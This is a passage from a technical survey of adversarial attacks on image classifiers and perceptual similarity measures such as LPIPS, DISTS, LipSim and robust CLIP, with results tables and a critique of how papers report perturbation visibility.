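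Jordan and colleagues' attack both adds noise to the picture and warps it. Noise of up to 8 levels reduced a defended CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 36.1%, with an average LPIPS of 0.0028. When each pixel could also move by up to 0.4 pixels, accuracy fell to 22.8% and LPIPS to 0.0026, and SSIM improved slightly. Warping is effective at edges, where neighbouring pixels differ, while noise can also change plain areas, where moving pixels has little effect. They conclude that combined attacks are both stronger and harder to see, but their evidence that the attacks are harder to see comes from LPIPS and SSIM scores, not from human viewers.

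PPGD, one of the two attacks by Laidlaw and colleagues, adapts projected gradient descent to LPIPS. For a small step δ, the LPIPS distance is approximately the length of Jδ, where J contains the rates at which the scaled activations change with the pixel values. This is the local model of visibility from earlier, with M = JᵀJ. If g is the gradient of the loss, the best step with an LPIPS distance of η is

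$$\delta = \eta\,\frac{M^{-1}g}{\sqrt{g^{T}M^{-1}g}}$$

If M is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary l2 step along the gradient. In the earlier example of two neighbouring pixels, M has 1 on the diagonal and −0.9 elsewhere, so changing both pixels together is hard to see. Suppose only the left pixel affects the loss, so that g = (1, 0). The l2 step changes only that pixel, whereas the formula gives η(2.29, 2.06), which changes both pixels almost equally and raises the loss 2.3 times as much for the same predicted visibility.

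For a real image M is too large to invert, so PPGD approximates the step with a few rounds of a standard method for solving linear equations. After each step it pulls the image back within the limit. LPA, the stronger attack, maximises the loss minus a penalty that applies only when the LPIPS distance exceeds the limit ε:

$$\mathcal{L}(f(\tilde x),y)-\lambda\max\left(0,\;d(\tilde x,x)-\varepsilon\right)$$

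It begins with a small λ and multiplies it by ten whenever the result lies outside the limit.

### Training within an LPIPS limit

Perceptual adversarial training follows the formula of Mądry and colleagues but lets the attacker choose any image within an LPIPS limit. Either AlexNet or the classifier being trained can compute LPIPS. Laidlaw and colleagues tested the resulting models against the five conventional attacks, none of which was used in training. The table gives accuracy on 100 ImageNet categories at the middle limits of the visibility study. "All five" counts only the images that a model classified correctly under every attack.

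| Trained against | Unaltered images | l∞ | l2 | JPEG | stAdv | ReColorAdv | All five | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ attacks | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| l2 attacks | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| LPIPS attacks (own network) | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% | 2.4% |
| LPIPS attacks (AlexNet) | 75.7% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 55.9% | 39.0% | 40.8% | 25.5% | 1.6% |

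The model trained with AlexNet's LPIPS matches the l2 model on unaltered images and under l2 attack. It is clearly better against warping and recolouring, the attacks in the last two columns, which the l2 model handles badly. These two attacks account for most of the gain. On this evidence, an LPIPS limit defines a better set of training images than an l2 limit.

To explain the result, Laidlaw and colleagues measured the attacks' outputs. The lp distances varied enormously between kinds of attack, so an l2 bound that covered them all would be too large to train with. The LPIPS distances varied much less.

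On CIFAR-10, the best LPIPS-trained model had 27.8% accuracy against all the conventional attacks in the test, compared with 21.4% for a model trained directly on the worst of those attacks for each image. But the LPIPS model classified 71.6% of unaltered images correctly, while the other model classified 84.0% correctly.

People noticed the recolouring in 42% of pairs at the limit used, so the 32.5% accuracy doesn't measure resistance to invisible changes. The result is also from 2020, and all of these models failed almost completely against LPA. The clearest progress since then has been in making the similarity measures themselves harder to fool.

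### Fooling the similarity measure

Since LPIPS uses a neural network, an attacker can perturb an image to change the LPIPS distance instead of the classifier's answer. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, tested this on the patches from BAPPS. They kept the 12,227 cases where all five viewers chose the same distorted patch as closer to the reference. They then perturbed the patch that the measure scored as closer, changing each value by less than 4 levels, until the measure scored the other patch as closer. They judged by eye that people would not see the perturbation.

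The table shows their results for PGD. The last column combines the other two and gives the share of all cases in which the measure's choice matched people's and did not change under attack. DISTS is a learned measure that compares the overall structure and texture of network features instead of matching them position by position.

| Measure | Same choice as people | Of those, reversed by PGD | Same choice and not reversed |
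|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | 79.7% | 24% | 61% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% | 38% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92.4% | 78% | 20% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 89.8% | 88% | 11% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 21% | 72% |

LPIPS predicts people's choices much better than l2 without an attack, but much worse under attack. DISTS does better than l2 in both conditions, so a measure learned from images doesn't have to be worse than l2 under attack. But changing a single pixel reversed 67% of DISTS's correct choices, compared with 43% for l2 and 82% for LPIPS with AlexNet.

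By the triangle inequality, a perturbation can't change an image's l2 distance from a reference by more than the perturbation's own l2 norm. PGD can therefore change which of two distorted patches is closer to the reference in l2 only if their distances were similar to begin with. LPIPS lacks this protection because it compares a neural network's activations, and the network can magnify a small change in the pixels into a large change in those activations.

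Attackers don't need access to the measure they want to fool. Ghildyal and Liu made 2,726 perturbed patches by attacking the AlexNet version of LPIPS, using warping followed by 20 steps of PGD, and then tested them on other measures. The patches reversed 43% of the correct choices made by the VGG version of LPIPS and 33% of those made by DISTS, but only 12% of those made by l2.

In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) attacked the LPIPS distance directly, searching for a perturbation with an l∞ norm of at most 0.05 that moved an image's features as far as possible. Nearly every image in their test then had an LPIPS distance above 0.5 from its source. Citing Laidlaw and colleagues, they treat 0.5 as the point where people can see a difference, and conclude that LPIPS distances are large where people see almost no difference.

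Both parts of that comparison are doubtful. In the visibility study, people judged pairs different only 9% of the time for PPGD and 27% for LPA at a limit of 0.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a norm of 0.05 is almost 13 levels, and the perturbations may well have been visible, since people had noticed l∞ attacks of 8 levels in 39% of pairs.

These attacks mostly give a faint change a large distance. The opposite error, a visible change with a low distance, matters more to a researcher who cites a low LPIPS distance as proof of invisibility. People noticed LPA's changes more often than PPGD's within the same limit, which is some evidence of that error. The eigen-distortion experiments by Berardino and colleagues also suggest that this error occurs.

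### What robust measures cost

R-LPIPS retrains LPIPS on perturbed patches, much as adversarial training retrains a classifier on perturbed images. This slightly lowers its agreement with people, from 69.8% to 69.2% averaged over the six kinds of distortion in BAPPS. It modestly raises agreement under attack, from 59.9% to 62.4% when an l∞ attack of 8/255 perturbs one of the patches. Guessing would give 50%.

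When R-LPIPS replaced LPIPS as the limit on the LPA attack, the accuracy of two perceptually trained CIFAR-10 models fell from 2.1% and 9.8% to 0.0% and 0.2%. Both attacks had a limit of 0.5, but R-LPIPS gives much lower values to the same perturbation, so its limit allowed larger changes. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the R-LPIPS attack is better at finding subtle perturbations.

LipSim offers a mathematical guarantee. Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, started from DreamSim, a measure that combines three large image networks and has learned from people's choices. Its training images, a collection called NIGHTS, are generated pictures that vary in such things as pose, colour and the number of objects. The researchers trained a new network f to imitate DreamSim, but built it so that its output can't move further than its input:

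$$\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2 \le \|\delta\|_2$$

The outputs have length 1, and the distance between two images is 1 − f(x)·f(x′). Suppose LipSim scores x₁ as closer to x than x₀, and let m be the difference between the two distances. Then m = f(x)·(f(x₁) − f(x₀)), and perturbing x by δ can't change m by more than ‖δ‖₂‖f(x₁) − f(x₀)‖₂. The choice is therefore safe as long as

$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{m}{\|f(x_1)-f(x_0)\|_2}$$

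On NIGHTS, an attack with an l2 norm of 2 cut DreamSim's agreement with people from 96.2% to 0.9%, but cut LipSim's only from 85.6% to 72.2%. On unattacked images, LipSim's agreement was about 11 percentage points lower than DreamSim's. LipSim's proven robustness covers much smaller perturbations. At an l2 norm of 0.42, the version with the strongest guarantees was proven to choose correctly in 25.4% of cases. A perturbation of that norm, spread evenly over a 224×224 image, changes each color value by less than a third of a level.

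The guarantee also depends on l2, the measure that learned distances were meant to replace. The guarantee limits the effect of every perturbation with a small l2 norm, visible or not.

More recent work has reduced the cost. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, began with CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. They retrained its image network φ so that a perturbed image gives nearly the same output as the unaltered image gave in the original network:

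$$\min_{\phi}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\left\|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)-\phi(x+\delta)\right\|_2^2$$

They then attacked several measures by perturbing the reference image. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each measure chose the same image as people did.

| Measure | NIGHTS | NIGHTS, l∞ of 4/255 | NIGHTS, l2 of 3 | BAPPS | BAPPS, l∞ of 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
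| CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 26.9% | 72.8% | 7.0% |
| LipSim | 85.1% | 32.8% | 53.1% | 73.1% | 7.0% |
| Robust CLIP | 90.6% | 74.3% | 66.1% | 74.0% | 19.0% |
| Robust CLIP, tuned on NIGHTS | 95.3% | 85.6% | 81.6% | 74.9% | 30.2% |

Robust training improved CLIP's agreement with people even without an attack. Croce and colleagues suggest that it suppresses fragile features, which people don't use, much as adversarial training makes a classifier's gradients easier to recognise. After tuning, robust CLIP is within a percentage point of DreamSim on NIGHTS and slightly better on BAPPS. R-LPIPS looks far weaker here than in its own paper, although the attack here had half the budget. Under attack, even the best measure agrees with people less often than chance on BAPPS.

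Robust CLIP is useful for tasks such as filtering, where small changes to an image shouldn't matter. In one test, a filter detected pornography by comparing each picture with labelled examples. Under an l∞ attack of 8/255 designed to make the filter classify pornographic pictures as harmless, the filter caught 75.0% of them with robust CLIP and 4.2% with ordinary CLIP.

NIGHTS and BAPPS test which of two images is more like a third, not whether people can see a perturbation. Robust training may make a measure worse at detecting visible noise, because it trains the network to ignore every l∞ perturbation within the budget. At 4 levels, the budget used for robust CLIP, a majority of people in the bird survey recognised the attacked images. A measure that ignores such changes can correctly match the original and attacked images as the same bird but fail to detect that the attacked one looks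 grainy.

So visibility and content need different measures, because a measure of visibility has to respond to faint noise that a measure of content should ignore. As Tramèr and colleagues argued, no measure could preserve labels perfectly without also solving the classification task.

### How papers report visibility now

Many recent papers report SSIM and LPIPS alongside a norm, and some add several other scores. *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization* (2025) reports PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and the total CIEDE2000 colour difference. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) uses nine scores, including some computed from the altered image alone, without the original.

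Using more visibility scores doesn't help if researchers tune the attack to them. In the second of these papers, the researchers chose the setting for each attack that gave the best visibility scores on the same 1,000 images they used for evaluation. The reported scores may therefore be better than they would be on new images.

Some papers still treat a low LPIPS score as proof that a perturbation is invisible. *T-MLA* (2025), which attacks neural networks that compress images, calls its perturbations "perceptually invisible" because their LPIPS averages 0.0028, below a supposed visibility threshold of 0.01. The claim is plausible, but LPIPS adds little evidence for it, because the paper also reports PSNR values above 50 dB, where the typical change to a pixel value is less than one intensity level.

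The scores can also rank methods differently. *Anti-I2V* (2026) perturbs photographs to stop video generators from animating them. It has the lowest SSIM of the six methods it compares, at 0.80, but its LPIPS of 0.200 is better than three of theirs. The paper attributes its low SSIM and PSNR to colour changes that people notice less than those scores imply. That may be true, but researchers can always prefer the score that favours their new method, and only a test with human viewers could confirm the explanation.

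Two papers on detectors of AI-generated images show a larger disagreement. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports an attack with an LPIPS of about 0.24 and an SSIM of about 0.96, while *RAID* (2025) reports one with an LPIPS of 0.24 but an SSIM of only 0.63. The papers use different images and possibly different versions of LPIPS, so both sets of scores may be correct, but an LPIPS value means little without those details.

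Comparing an attack with ordinary edits gives such numbers some context but can mislead. The 2026 paper on image detectors compares its attacks with JPEG compression, blur and noise, and finds that JPEG has a lower LPIPS even when it leaves significant artefacts. An attack with a lower LPIPS than a heavily compressed copy could still be easy to see.

The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) notes that computed scores don't always match human vision and describes tests with viewers as a direct check. *RAID* had no such test, so it treats a low LPIPS as evidence of "lower measured distortion, not of human imperceptibility". At budgets of 8, 16 and 32 levels, its average LPIPS was 0.09, 0.24 and 0.40, and its average SSIM was 0.85, 0.63 and 0.47. The paper doesn't call its perturbations imperceptible even at 8 levels.
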